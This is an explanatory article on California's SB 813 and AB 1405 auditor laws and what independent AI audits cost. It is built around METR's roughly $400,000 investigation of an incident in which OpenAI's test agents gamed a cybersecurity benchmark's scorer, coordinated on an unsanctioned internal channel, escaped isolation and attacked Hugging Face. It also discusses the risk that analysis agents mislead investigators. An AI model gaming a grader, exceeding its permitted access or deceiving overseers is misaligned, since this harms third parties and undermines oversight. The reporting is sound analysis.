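# The $400,000 AI investigation and the cost of independent audits under California's auditor laws

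## The investigation, the news report and the $400,000 figure

In July 2026, AI systems that OpenAI was testing attacked another company, Hugging Face. Three researchers from outside OpenAI then investigated the attack. The records held far more text than three people could read, so the researchers had an AI model do most of the reading. They estimated that running the model cost roughly $400,000, which OpenAI paid. Four days after their report came out, California's legislature passed a bill on who may independently assess AI systems. A news article soon connected the investigation to the bill and presented the $400,000 as a first price for independent checking of AI.

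An independent assessment is done by people who do not work for the company that built the system. They need the company's models, its records and a lot of computing power, all of which the company usually controls. California now has two laws on these assessments. According to CIO Dive, Senate Bill 813 (SB 813) sets out how third-party organizations can assess AI systems, and Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405) creates a state registry of AI auditors. How much such laws achieve depends partly on what the assessments cost and who pays for them. The investigation of the July attack is a concrete example, but to use it, one has to know what the $400,000 measures.

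### Tokens, credits, agents and transcripts

A language model handles text in tokens, each roughly a short word or a piece of a longer one. Companies that sell access to their models charge by the token, at a public price per million tokens called the list price. Customers who run a model from their own software use the company's programming interface, or API, and pay from a prepaid balance of API credits, counted in dollars. When OpenAI gives someone free credits, it provides computing rather than money, and the dollar amount reflects what it charges for that computing. OpenAI's own cost of providing it is different, and outsiders cannot work it out from the list price.

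An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, sometimes for days. At each step it writes out some reasoning, takes an action such as running a command, and reads the result. A transcript is the record of one agent's reasoning and actions during one run. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), the three investigators of the July incident, wrote in their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the transcripts were "often many millions of tokens" each. In *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, a column for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2026) compared the combined text of the transcripts to about 10,000 typical novels. That looks low, because a 100,000-word novel is perhaps 130,000 tokens, so 10,000 novels spread over some 1,300 transcripts would make only about a million tokens each.

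### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had to break into a piece of software using one specified weakness, and an automatic scorer graded the result. The test's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be broken in the specified way, which they had not intended, so many agents had an impossible task.

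OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but on July 8 some of them began leaving messages for each other on an internal system that OpenAI had not set up for that purpose. Wijk and colleagues found that by July 13 roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, most of them about ways to cheat on the test. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' AI models and datasets.

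The agents' written reasoning shows that they were mainly looking for information about the scorer, so that they could make a cheat pass as legitimate work. They had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding each other. They believed the scorer checked how each agent had reached its answer, though OpenAI had never put such a check in place.

OpenAI did not know about the breach until about a week after it happened. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), published in Fortune, gives the dates. Hugging Face disclosed the incident on July 16. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on July 19, OpenAI found evidence on July 20 that its own agents were responsible, and it publicly admitted this on July 21.

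About 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released and did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

### Three investigators and six days

On July 29 OpenAI reached an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation. METR sent two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra. The third investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another nonprofit, and worked under contract to METR (Axios, *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). The agreement covered seven questions, nearly all about what the agents did and why. It left out OpenAI's safeguards and its plans for repairing them.

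The investigation was planned for two days on OpenAI's premises, from the evening of July 29 to the evening of July 31. In their first report to OpenAI, the investigators raised questions about how the company had put the data together, and OpenAI invited them back for August 5 and 6. In their second report, they noted that the data were incomplete, and a third visit followed on August 15 and 16. Until then, they had worked from about 285 transcripts. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them a set of 1,196, chosen with a broader search and partly overlapping the first, which brought the total to about 1,300.

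Nobody could read all of that in six days, so the investigators used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol as analysis agents to look for patterns and pick out passages for a human to inspect. Often one agent managed a tree of others. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of their own, which were also hard to check. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they often had to take the agents' findings on trust. They also write that an investigation like this one would have been "completely infeasible" in the time without AI help.

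The $400,000 figure appears twice in their report, in a footnote near the beginning and in the account of how the investigation ran. Both times it is a rough estimate ("roughly ~$400K") of the API credits they used over the six days. The footnote is attached to a sentence about independence. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the assessment but accepted the free credits, both in line with its standard policy. The estimate comes from the investigators rather than from an OpenAI invoice, and it covers only the cost of running the model.

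### From METR's footnote to Sacramento

METR published its report on August 26, the same day OpenAI published its own. According to Forlini, METR's ran to 91 pages and OpenAI's to 37. On August 27, Perrigo's TIME article *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (2026) gave the figure as "an estimated $400,000 in OpenAI API credits" and added that the researchers warned that relying on AI could weaken their investigation. On August 28, Albergotti gave it as "the equivalent of $400,000." Both wordings match the source. Albergotti also concluded that keeping AI in check may take so much investment that governments will have to support it.

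SB 813, meanwhile, was nearing the end of a slow legislative process. Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney had introduced it in February 2025. It stalled in a Senate committee that May and was revived the following January. LegiScan's log of the bill, *CA SB813* (2026), lists the last votes in both chambers on August 30. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9, together with AB 1405. McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary and says it takes effect on January 1.

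TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) connected the two stories. It was published on the technology news site The Next Web on September 5, between the votes and the signing. The article says the "standing objection" to schemes like California's is that verification is "impossible or unaffordable", and that the investigation of the Hugging Face attack has now provided a figure for the cost. It also objects that the only large example so far lacked independence, because "the tool, the subject and the funder were the same company." It compares California with the European Union, which had appointed a panel of 60 independent experts in June, and says that none of these arrangements settles who pays for the computing.

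Senator Jerry McNerney's office posted the opening of the article on its news page. Legislators' offices tend to post most of the coverage they get, so this is at most weak evidence that his staff did not see the $400,000 figure as a threat to the bill.

### How accurate the article is

TNW's central claim is correct. The investigators used roughly $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI provided free. The article credits TIME for the detail that the credits were free, but both facts are in METR's own report. The article doesn't mention that the $400,000 figure is METR's estimate.

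The word "funder" is imprecise because OpenAI financed only the model's reading. METR took no money for the three researchers' work, and the $400,000 doesn't include the value of their time. The line under the article's headline, which describes OpenAI as supplying "the credits that paid for the inquiry," would naturally lead a reader to think OpenAI financed the whole investigation. The article's last paragraph is more exact, since it describes OpenAI as paying only for "the compute," meaning the computing power. That is still a substantial gift from the company under investigation. But lending an investigator expensive equipment gives a company a different kind of hold from paying the investigator's salary, and the phrase about tool, subject and funder doesn't distinguish between them.

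The news article understates the connection between the model that read the transcripts and the attackers when it says the model came "from the same family". GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts, and it was also one of the two models in the attack, so other copies of it had written some of them. Those copies made up about 5% of the 700 agents in the attack, or about 35, and Greenblatt's summary, posted the day after the report, also puts the model's share at roughly 5% of the activity. Its share was somewhat larger among the agents that used the message board, whether or not they joined the attack: it produced 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the larger set, or about a tenth. Someone who read only the article could easily think that the model mainly responsible for the attack had also reviewed the evidence. That model was the unreleased one, which the investigators could not run.

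It is less clear how reassuring the 5% is, because the investigators' worry about GPT-5.6 Sol did not depend on a head count. They were worried because copies of the model had cooperated at length with other agents in activity they recognized as unwanted, and because reading about this cooperation might prompt the analysis agents to do something similar. TNW correctly quotes the investigators as unable to rule out that the model "lied or deliberately presented a misleading picture," but omits their next statement, that they noticed no specific case of lying, though they were not confident they would have caught one.

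The article also gets the authorship wrong. It describes Greenblatt as the person "who wrote the report for METR," but METR lists three contributors. The mistake is understandable, because Greenblatt is listed first and coined the widely quoted term "slop-vestigation" ("slop" is slang for careless machine-made text). The article presents the term as Greenblatt's plain description of the work. In Albergotti's fuller quotation, Greenblatt used it "semi-jokingly" to make a point about how far the team had relied on AI.

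The number of agent messages in the investigation has also caused confusion. Sloan (2026), in *Slop-vestigation and the digital pantograph*, a blog post from the day of the report, refers to about 1.2 million. The message board held 1.2 million entries, but the great majority were fragments of files that agents had split up to share. When the fragments are reassembled, the total is the 70,000 or so messages and files that Wijk and colleagues counted.

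The TNW article reverses the two chambers' roles in the vote, though the error doesn't affect the law itself. It reports that the Assembly "concurred in amendments" on August 30, but SB 813 began in the Senate, so the Assembly amended the bill and the Senate had to concur. According to LegiScan, the Assembly passed the amended bill by 67 votes to 6, and the Senate accepted the changes the same day with no votes against. The TNW article cites Semafor for the bill's passage. That must be a different piece from Albergotti's column, which came out two days before the vote.

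A larger problem is inferring from the $400,000 figure that verification is unaffordable. The article does not name anyone who holds that view, and it does not claim that $400,000 is a lot. That claim would depend on who is paying, since the sum would be a serious expense for a small nonprofit but a trivial one for OpenAI.

It isn't clear that the investigation was a trial run of the verification California wants to organize, as TNW treats it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt were reconstructing a single event after the fact from a very large number of records, most of which existed only because hundreds of agents had spent days writing to each other. SB 813 concerns organizations that assess AI systems and models, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Some of those assessments might require reading many transcripts and others none. Which of them the $400,000 figure can help estimate the cost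 of depends on what the two laws require an assessor to do.

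## What SB 813 and AB 1405 require

SB 813 and AB 1405 regulate the people who check AI systems and place almost no duties on the companies that build them. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to work out how it will recognize expert assessors, which the law calls independent verification organizations (IVOs). AB 1405 requires the same agency to run a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, it also bars anyone not on the register from carrying out one kind of audit.

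The final texts of SB 813 and AB 1405 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026; CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) identically define a "covered AI audit" as one whose purpose is "to assess internal controls, processes, or systems" that someone has put in place for an AI system or model and that are "necessary for compliance with state law."

A covered AI audit examines the arrangements that a California law makes necessary for governing a company's AI, such as written procedures, monitoring and technical safeguards. Measuring how well a model can hack is not a covered AI audit on its own, and neither is checking whether a company complies with European law.

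For example, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025 as SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework," a document on how they handle certain severe risks. Someone who checks whether a developer follows its framework is conducting a covered AI audit. So is someone who checks a chatbot company's procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, because another 2025 law requires that procedure.

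The earlier version of AB 1405 that the Senate Committee on Appropriations analyzed in *AB 1405* (2025) covered an audit only if a state statute required it. California had no such statute, so the register would have had nothing to cover. The final wording drops that condition. If a company voluntarily hires an outsider to check its compliance with California law, that check is now a covered AI audit, and from 2029 the outsider will have to register.

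### How SB 813 shrank

The SB 813 that Newsom signed is much weaker than the version the Senate passed 31–7 in January. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), the January version would have created a state commission to designate IVOs. The IVOs would have certified AI models that met their requirements and revoked certification from those that stopped meeting them.

In the July version of the bill, the commission had seven members and would have written two levels of standards. A "minimum compliance standard" would have covered what state law requires, and an "advanced safety standard" would have covered systems that go well beyond it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described this version in detail in its July 1 analysis, *SB 813* (2026), and called the IVOs "effectively super-auditors." None of these provisions became law, so the analysis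 is a poor guide to what California enacted.

On August 13, the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed SB 813 on condition that its "contingency language" be removed (*Suspense File Hearing*, 2026). That probably refers to a clause under which SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405 did too. Amendments on August 24 removed the commission and both levels of standards, and made explicit that no company has to undergo an audit. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, welcomed these changes in a letter the next day but still opposed the bill. OpenAI, a member of the group, supported both bills. The Assembly amended SB 813 again on August 26, four days before the final votes.

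Seven senators had voted against the bill earlier, but none opposed it in the final Senate vote. LegiScan lists that vote as 39 to 0 in its roll call and 37 to 0 in its history of the bill.

### How an organization becomes an IVO

The Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to write rules on what an applicant must submit, how IVOs will be chosen, and how they can be suspended or removed. The deadline applies only to these rules, although TNW reported it as the deadline for certifying the organizations themselves. SB 813 sets no date for the first designation and does not explicitly require the agency to designate anyone. It only implies designation, by defining an IVO as an auditor that the agency has designated.

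SB 813's criteria concern any AI system or model "in operation," which could be a hospital's scheduling software or the next GPT. The same article described the framework more narrowly, as one for testing frontier models (the most advanced ones) before their release.

An applicant must show its qualifications and describe the benchmarks, metrics and methods it intends to use. The agency must then consider at least whether the applicant can assess an AI system's risks, whether it has enough technical expertise on staff, how it handles conflicts of interest, and whether it is independent of the companies it assesses. As the Business Software Alliance pointed out, these requirements don't include a minimum record of past assessments, accreditation, or an outside check that the applicant's methods work. The agency could add such conditions when it writes the criteria.

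Under the law, an IVO should have "no operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses or that company's affiliates, and should reach its conclusions free of the company's control. The company may pay it "reasonable market rates," but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result.

The agency must set up working groups to advise on standards and criteria, and these must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must report the groups' findings to the Legislature. It must also follow existing professional audit standards where practicable and let companies reuse similar audits they have already paid for.

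Under SB 813, designation gives an IVO the state's recognition of its expertise, which may help it win clients. It does not let the IVO approve a model or block its release, and companies can still hire any other assessor for the same work. An IVO must report every year to the agency and the Legislature, starting no earlier than 12 months after designation. The report covers the IVO's own methods and any changes in its governance or funding, but it need not include findings about AI systems.

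If someone sues over harm that an AI system caused, the fact that an audit followed a standard "identified" under SB 813 is relevant but not conclusive evidence. This could give companies a reason to buy audits as a legal defense, even though the law doesn't require them to. It is hard to judge how strong that reason is, because the law doesn't explain who identifies a standard or how.

Virginia's governor approved a bill on independent verification organizations (IVOs) on April 8, and it took effect on July 1, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). This makes it doubtful that California was first on IVOs, although Newsom's office called the state's two laws first-in-the-nation safeguards, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

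### The auditor register

AB 1405 is stricter than SB 813 but applies later. By January 1, 2029, the Government Operations Agency must open the AI Auditor Registry on its website, set an annual fee, and give the public a way to report misconduct by auditors. From that date, nobody may "offer, sell, or conduct" a covered AI audit without registering.

To register, an auditor must provide its name and contact details, the California laws under which it audits, any certifications it holds, and a description of its services in at most 500 words. It must also submit a standard operating procedure that names the standards it applies and gives the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The auditor doesn't have to pass an examination or meet a minimum qualification to register, although it must staff each audit with people competent to do it. The agency must post a notice that registration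 is not an endorsement.

Most of the law's substance is in the rules about conflicts of interest:

- An auditor may not take on a company if it has a financial, business or employment tie that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such a tie.
- It may not audit its own work, such as a safeguard it designed for the client.
- Its staff may not look for a job with the client while they are working on the audit.
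- It may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for whatever is under audit.

The 2025 version of the employment rule barred an auditor from working for a client for 12 months after an audit. Under the final text, an individual auditor can begin job talks with the client as soon as the audit is finished.

A registered auditor must follow widely recognized industry standards, "to the extent appropriate standards are available." That qualification may apply often at first. Business groups opposing AB 1405 described the field of AI auditing as "virtually non-existent" in a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length. They had an interest in saying so, but the committee itself concluded that the lack of a professional framework was the main obstacle to requiring audits.

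After the audit, the auditor gives the client a signed report. The report must cover the audit's scope, results and supporting evidence, and suggest remedies for deficiencies where appropriate. It must also describe what the auditor could not assess and, within the audit's scope, whether the client follows its own safety procedures. The auditor must keep the supporting records for at least 10 years. AB 1405 does not require the auditor or the client to publish the report or send it to the state, so a covered AI audit could stay private, unlike METR's published report.

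Enforcement under AB 1405 looks weak. The agency may investigate complaints about registered auditors, and it may remove violators from the register and refer them to the state's Attorney General. Before removing an auditor, it must give notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. AB 1405 itself sets no fines, and its enforcement clause covers only registered auditors. Selling covered AI audits without registering is illegal, but the act sets no penalty for doing so.

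Licensed accountants must still register, but they are treated as meeting the law's rules on reports and independence if they follow their own profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy. Large accounting firms already have the staff and procedures to follow those standards, so they may find it easier to enter the market than small research groups.

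### Whether any developer must undergo an audit

Neither law requires any developer to undergo an audit, although the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* could suggest otherwise. SB 813 explicitly states that nobody needs to engage an IVO or undergo a covered AI audit to develop, deploy or operate an AI system in California. AB 1405 regulates how auditors behave once a company has hired them.

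Legislators have tried several times to go further. One draft of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but the final act left out that requirement. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found that no bill requiring independent audits of AI had yet become law in California.

Companion chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support, may be an exception. SB 1119 concerns the safety of children who use them. In April the Senate Judiciary Committee said the bill would require the companies that run these chatbots to undergo annual independent audits. The Assembly passed it on August 31, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026). Ten days later, Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Newsom had signed a set of bills to protect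 children online, including limits on chatbot sessions. If the audit requirement became law, these companies would have to buy audits, but the audits would cover children's safety with chatbots, not agents escaping a cybersecurity test.

### Access to data, models and computing

SB 813 and AB 1405 give auditors no right to see a company's records or run its model, so an auditor cannot compel a company that refuses. Neither law mentions computing power.

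AB 1405 deals with missing access only by requiring disclosure. The auditor's report must describe any "material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access" the auditor faced. The report is addressed to the audited company, so an auditor who was refused access can only report the refusal to the company that made it. The rule still gives companies some reason to grant access, because a company that wants to show customers or a court a clean report will not want it to list refusals. Even without such a rule, METR got more transcripts from OpenAI after reporting gaps in the data.

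The final California laws leave an auditor's access to company materials to the contract between the auditor and the company, which is also how METR got access to OpenAI's records. The draft of SB 53 that included annual audits went further and would have given auditors whatever materials they reasonably needed. Illinois's SB 315, which the state legislature passed this year, would give auditors the same access and requires large frontier developers to hire outside auditors annually.

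### Who pays the auditor and the state

The client pays the auditor, which both laws expressly allow. Neither law includes public funding for audits, a cap on auditors' fees, or any provision for free computing credits. If reading a company's records takes $400,000 of computing, the auditor and the client have to agree on who pays for it.

Under AB 1405, auditors pay the state an annual registration fee. The Government Operations Agency must set the fee by January 1, 2029, at no more than the reasonable cost of running the program. The fees go into a new AI Auditors Registration Fund, and the agency can spend the money only after the Legislature appropriates it. SB 813 sets no fee for organizations that apply to become IVOs, so the agency will presumably pay for reviewing their applications from its ordinary budget.

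In August 2025 the agency estimated that AB 1405 would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year. The Senate Committee on Appropriations reported that this would pay for building and maintaining the online system, staff, handling complaints, and managing the fund. If the agency recovered all of it from 100 registered auditors, each would owe $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily pay that, but for a small nonprofit it might equal a researcher's salary. The agency doesn't have to recover the full amount, though, and the estimate assumed that taxpayers would cover part of it. The estimate was also for an earlier version of the bill that defined the audits differently, so the final program may cost more or less.

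SB 813 has no comparable figure. In January, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses relayed the Senate Appropriations Committee's view that the costs to the Department of Justice and the courts were "unknown." The only firm number was about $10,500 in staff costs for an eight-hour day of court time. The committee expected more lawsuits because an earlier version of the bill contained a legal presumption tied to certain requirements, but the final law has no such presumption. The Justice Department's costs were for designating the assessors, a job that now belongs to the Government Operations Agency. These changes make the January analysis almost useless for estimating what SB 813 will cost.

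Much depends on rules that the agency has not settled or may revise, especially the fee and the IVO criteria. Newsom has also signed more AI legislation since the auditor laws. Worker protections come first in the headline of the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), published on September 30.

### Whether the METR investigation would count

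METR could qualify as an auditor. Under AB 1405, any person, partnership or corporation that assesses an AI system on behalf of a third party counts as an auditor, and SB 813 explicitly mentions nonprofits.

The investigation is almost certainly not a covered AI audit. Such an audit has to assess a company's "internal controls", which in this case are OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI's agreement with METR excluded those from the investigation. Finding out why the agents attacked Hugging Face also doesn't establish whether OpenAI complied with any California law. METR would therefore not need to register if it did the same work again in 2029.

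The definition of a covered AI audit depends on the audit's purpose, and the purpose here was to reconstruct an event. A different agreement about the same attack could have produced a covered audit. One could still argue for a broader reading, because the agents' conduct is evidence of how well OpenAI had isolated them, and isolation is a control.

If OpenAI had asked an auditor whether it was complying with SB 53, the auditor would have started by picking out the commitments in OpenAI's published framework that apply to tests inside the company. The auditor would then have checked whether OpenAI had each promised control in place, whether its staff used it, and whether it worked. For example, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert eleven days after the agents began leaving each other messages. If the framework commits OpenAI to monitoring internal tests, an auditor would want to know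 what the tool was set to look for, who received its alerts, and why none came sooner.

An auditor would find most of the answers in settings, access logs, emails and interviews. The auditor might also read some transcripts, but a sample would often be enough to show whether a control had failed. METR's investigators could not rely on a small sample because they had to explain how hundreds of agents came to cooperate, and the decisive message could have been in any transcript. A compliance audit might avoid the expense of having an AI model read every transcript, but it could still be expensive because people would have to do the interviews and judge what the law requires.

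IVOs are a closer match for METR, because SB 813 defines them by their expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems, which goes beyond legal compliance. But the law also defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits. Under a later clause, an IVO can register without carrying out compliance audits. The drafters seem to have wanted to include organizations that assess risk and leave compliance to others, but they didn't adjust the definitions to fit. The agency will have to resolve this conflict before a group like METR can know whether it qualifies.

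The agency would also have to decide how to treat the free credits. They are not payment at market rates, and it is debatable whether relying on them amounts to operational dependence on OpenAI. AB 1405's ban on auditing one's own work wouldn't help either, because it applies to the auditor and not to the auditor's software. An auditor could lawfully have a model read transcripts written by other copies of itself.

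## The arguments over whether independent audits are affordable

Neither California law pays for audits or sets their price, so companies will be audited only if someone is willing to pay. None of the opponents quoted in the Legislature's analyses of SB 813 made the "standing objection" that TNW mentions, that AI companies can't afford an audit. Some complained about costs, but their main complaint was that California was acting too early and on its own.

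The supporters said almost nothing about price, so the arguments over whether audits are affordable rest largely on METR's figure and on comparisons with other spending.

### What the opponents wrote

The Business Software Alliance gave five reasons for opposing SB 813 in a letter quoted in the final Senate analysis, which CalMatters reproduces on its page for the bill. It called a California framework "premature" while methods of checking AI are still developing. It considered the safeguards on assessors' competence too weak and wanted the state to build on international standards. It also preferred older tools such as impact assessments, which a company can carry out itself. Xinhua summarizes the group's objection to both laws similarly, as a worry that California-specific rules would add to regulatory fragmentation, and none of these points concerns the cost of an audit.

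The Alliance's remaining reason does involve cost, though indirectly. The group feared that letting courts treat audits as evidence could turn voluntary audits into "a de facto expectation." If two companies sell similar chatbots and only one has bought an audit, customers who sue the other company can have their lawyer ask why it didn't buy one. After enough such cases, most companies would buy audits, including those that had judged them a waste of money. Nobody knows yet whether courts will accept this line of argument.

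The California Chamber of Commerce came closer to an argument about cost. Writing about an earlier version of SB 813, it said that separate California criteria risked "increasing compliance costs," especially for smaller businesses that "may lack the resources to navigate multiple overlapping audit regimes." The Chamber was objecting to companies paying for several similar audits, which could be a problem even if each audit were cheap.

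TechNet, a technology trade group, gave examples of the overlap in a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Ohio was considering its own verification bill and Connecticut a pilot program. TechNet wrote that a company operating in several states could face conflicting best practices "without a clear corresponding improvement in safety outcomes." The final law partly addresses this complaint by requiring the agency to accept similar audits that a company has already bought, where practicable. By August 30, the Senate's analysis listed the Business Software Alliance as the only opponent.

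The closest match to TNW's "standing objection" is in a letter about AB 1405, in which the Chamber, TechNet and two other trade groups wrote that the field of AI auditing was "lacking sufficient resources for conducting invariably complex audits." "Resources" could mean money, staff or methods. According to a 2025 analysis by the California Legislature, a coalition including the Chamber called the bill premature because it would require audits before standards and qualified auditors existed. The bill did not require any audits, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that year.

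Business groups did object openly to the cost of AI audits in Sacramento, but over a different bill, AB 1018, which would require developers of software used for "consequential decisions" about people to hire independent auditors. The California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025), a letter to senators, has "COST DRIVER" at the top. According to LAist, a coalition of hospitals, the health care provider Kaiser Permanente and the software company Epic Systems argued that the bill would increase costs, and business groups feared that compliance would be expensive for companies and taxpayers. Cost probably came up there because AB 1018 would force companies to buy audits, while SB 813 and AB 1405 leave them free to refuse.

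### How the $400,000 helps the case against audits

METR's $400,000 figure gives opponents a stronger argument about cost than any in these letters. It covers only the computing for a single incident. Illinois's SB 315 would require an audit every year, and a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would require large developers to retain a licensed verification organization twice a year. If each audit under the federal draft used as much computing as METR's investigation, a developer would pay $800,000 a year, not including labor.

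The computing bill is also hard to predict. METR planned for two days but took six, and the number of transcripts more than quadrupled. An auditor who had agreed to a fixed fee after the first visit could easily have lost money.

Cash flow is a further problem because customers pay for API credits in advance. Unless the client supplies the credits, the auditor has to buy them and recover the money later. An auditor running three investigations of this size would have $1.2 million tied up in computing, which a large accounting firm could manage but few research nonprofits could.

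Many of an auditor's other costs hardly depend on how many clients it has. It needs expert staff, written procedures, a registration and a secure place to keep records for ten years. These costs are much lower per client for a firm with twenty clients than for a firm with two, so the market may end up with a few large firms, which could then charge more.

Even Fathom, the organization that sponsored SB 813, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2025 that only a handful of organizations, including itself, were likely to qualify as assessors. Three groups that opposed the bill doubted whether any American organization could qualify, except perhaps Fathom. Both estimates concerned an early version of the bill, in which assessors would have certified AI models as safe. The final law requires less of assessors, so more organizations should qualify.

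An investigation like METR's would cost a smaller developer more than it cost OpenAI. OpenAI could offer free credits because it sells the model that did the reading, so it paid only for the computing. A developer without a comparable model would have to buy the tokens from another company at list price. A $400,000 bill would be 8% of yearly revenue for a company that takes in $5 million.

Concern about audit costs has a precedent in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act required American public companies to have an outside auditor examine their internal controls over financial reporting, which is similar to what a covered AI audit does for AI. Small companies complained for years that the cost fell hardest on them, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest from the requirement.

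But METR's figure is poor evidence that AI audits would burden small developers. The cost of having a model read transcripts depends mainly on how much text there is, and a small company is unlikely to have hundreds of agents writing to each other for days. Its computing bill would probably be a small fraction of OpenAI's. Most of the burden would come from labor, which the $400,000 doesn't include.

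The complaint that audits come too soon is also relevant to their price. Financial auditors know when they can stop because they have standards for how many transactions to sample and how large an error has to be before it matters. An AI auditor has no comparable rule for transcripts, so a cautious one will keep reading, and the client can't easily tell whether the extra work is necessary. The opponents are right that this is a serious gap, but it is also a reason to write standards, which SB 813 at least begins to do by setting up working groups.

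Some of what the opponents asked for would make audits more expensive. In their letter on AB 1405, the four trade groups asked that auditors be certified professionals who face legal consequences for misconduct and negligence. Auditors would pass the cost of credentials and liability insurance on to their clients. These requirements might well be worth the higher price, but they would make it harder for a small nonprofit to enter the field.

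### The supporters' reasons

Supporters of the two laws argued that independent assessment was worth having but gave no estimate of its price. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, published by his office, Sen. Jerry McNerney says California had to act because Washington "is unable or unwilling to do so," and notes that the governor's own expert panel had recommended third-party evaluations. CIO Dive quotes Newsom as saying that the scale of the technology demands "sustained action from every level of government."

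OpenAI would have preferred a federal requirement but said California could help establish "the rules of the road" for a national system. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called the designation of IVOs a "simple but important step" toward having enough evaluators who can "check the homework" of AI developers. It has also proposed government or pooled funding for evaluators, which suggests it doesn't expect them to be able to fund themselves.

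Fathom comes closest to an economic argument, writing of an earlier version of SB 813 that a company verified by an IVO would gain an advantage over its competitors. If so, an audit could pay for itself through extra sales. CIO Dive reports that many businesses already voluntarily have outside firms audit their AI systems, so at least some kinds of audit must be worth their price to the buyer. But those audits are probably much smaller than METR's investigation.

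These supporters had interests too. Fathom expected to qualify as an assessor under the early version of the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic can afford audits much more easily than their smaller competitors, so a general expectation of audits would hurt them least.

The supporters' best reply on cost is that the framework is voluntary. A company that finds an audit too expensive can decline it, unless the Business Software Alliance turns out to be right about the courts. Miranda Bogen, chief technologist at the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, expects companies to have less choice in the future. She told CIO Dive that the laws are a first step toward a system with "more required or expected audits."

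### What $400,000 is to a developer

The investigation's computing bill is negligible for the largest developers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans up to $205 billion in capital spending in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). At $205 billion, Alphabet would spend about $390,000 a minute, roughly the investigation's entire computing bill.

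Alphabet is an extreme case, and it will use its new data centers for years. A fairer comparison is with the smallest company that would have to buy an annual audit under the Illinois bill, which applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. For a company just above that line, $400,000 is 0.08% of revenue. Even if staff time, legal advice and the company's own preparation raised the total to $2 million, the audit would cost about 0.4% of revenue.

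TNW reports that OpenAI already uses 20% of its compute to monitor its own systems, but it doesn't state the total. If OpenAI's computing cost only $1 billion a year, which is surely too low, 20% of that would be $200 million, or 500 times the $400,000 the investigators used.

AI developers and software companies now have token bills of the same order for single projects. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one of the company's models, working with one researcher, found a serious flaw in HAWK, a proposed digital signature standard. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, a quarter of METR's bill. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from Engineer's Codex, reports an AI bill of about $120,000 for rebuilding the software behind GitHub's coding agent, which came to more than 800,000 lines. Neither company had to treat its project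 as a major investment. OpenAI had a stronger reason to spend in August, since its agents had just attacked another company and it didn't fully know why.

Some kinds of independent assessment need very little computing. In December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), about a test in which models try to break into a simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. Designing and building the network must have cost far more, but the institute can reuse it to test other models. Anthropic's letter describes IVOs as doing this type of work, assessing what advanced models can do and how dangerous they could be. An IVO that mostly ran such tests might never have a computing bill as large as METR's.

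The biggest American corporations pay tens of millions of dollars a year for legally required independent audits of their finances, and they must disclose the fees to shareholders. METR's $400,000 computing bill is 1% of a $40 million audit fee. This comparison understates the relative cost of AI audits, because METR's figure leaves out people's time, which makes up most of a financial auditor's fee. Still, if wages and overhead made the investigation five times as expensive, it would cost 5% of such a fee. The two also differ in scope, since a financial audit covers a whole company for a year, while METR answered a limited set of questions about one incident.

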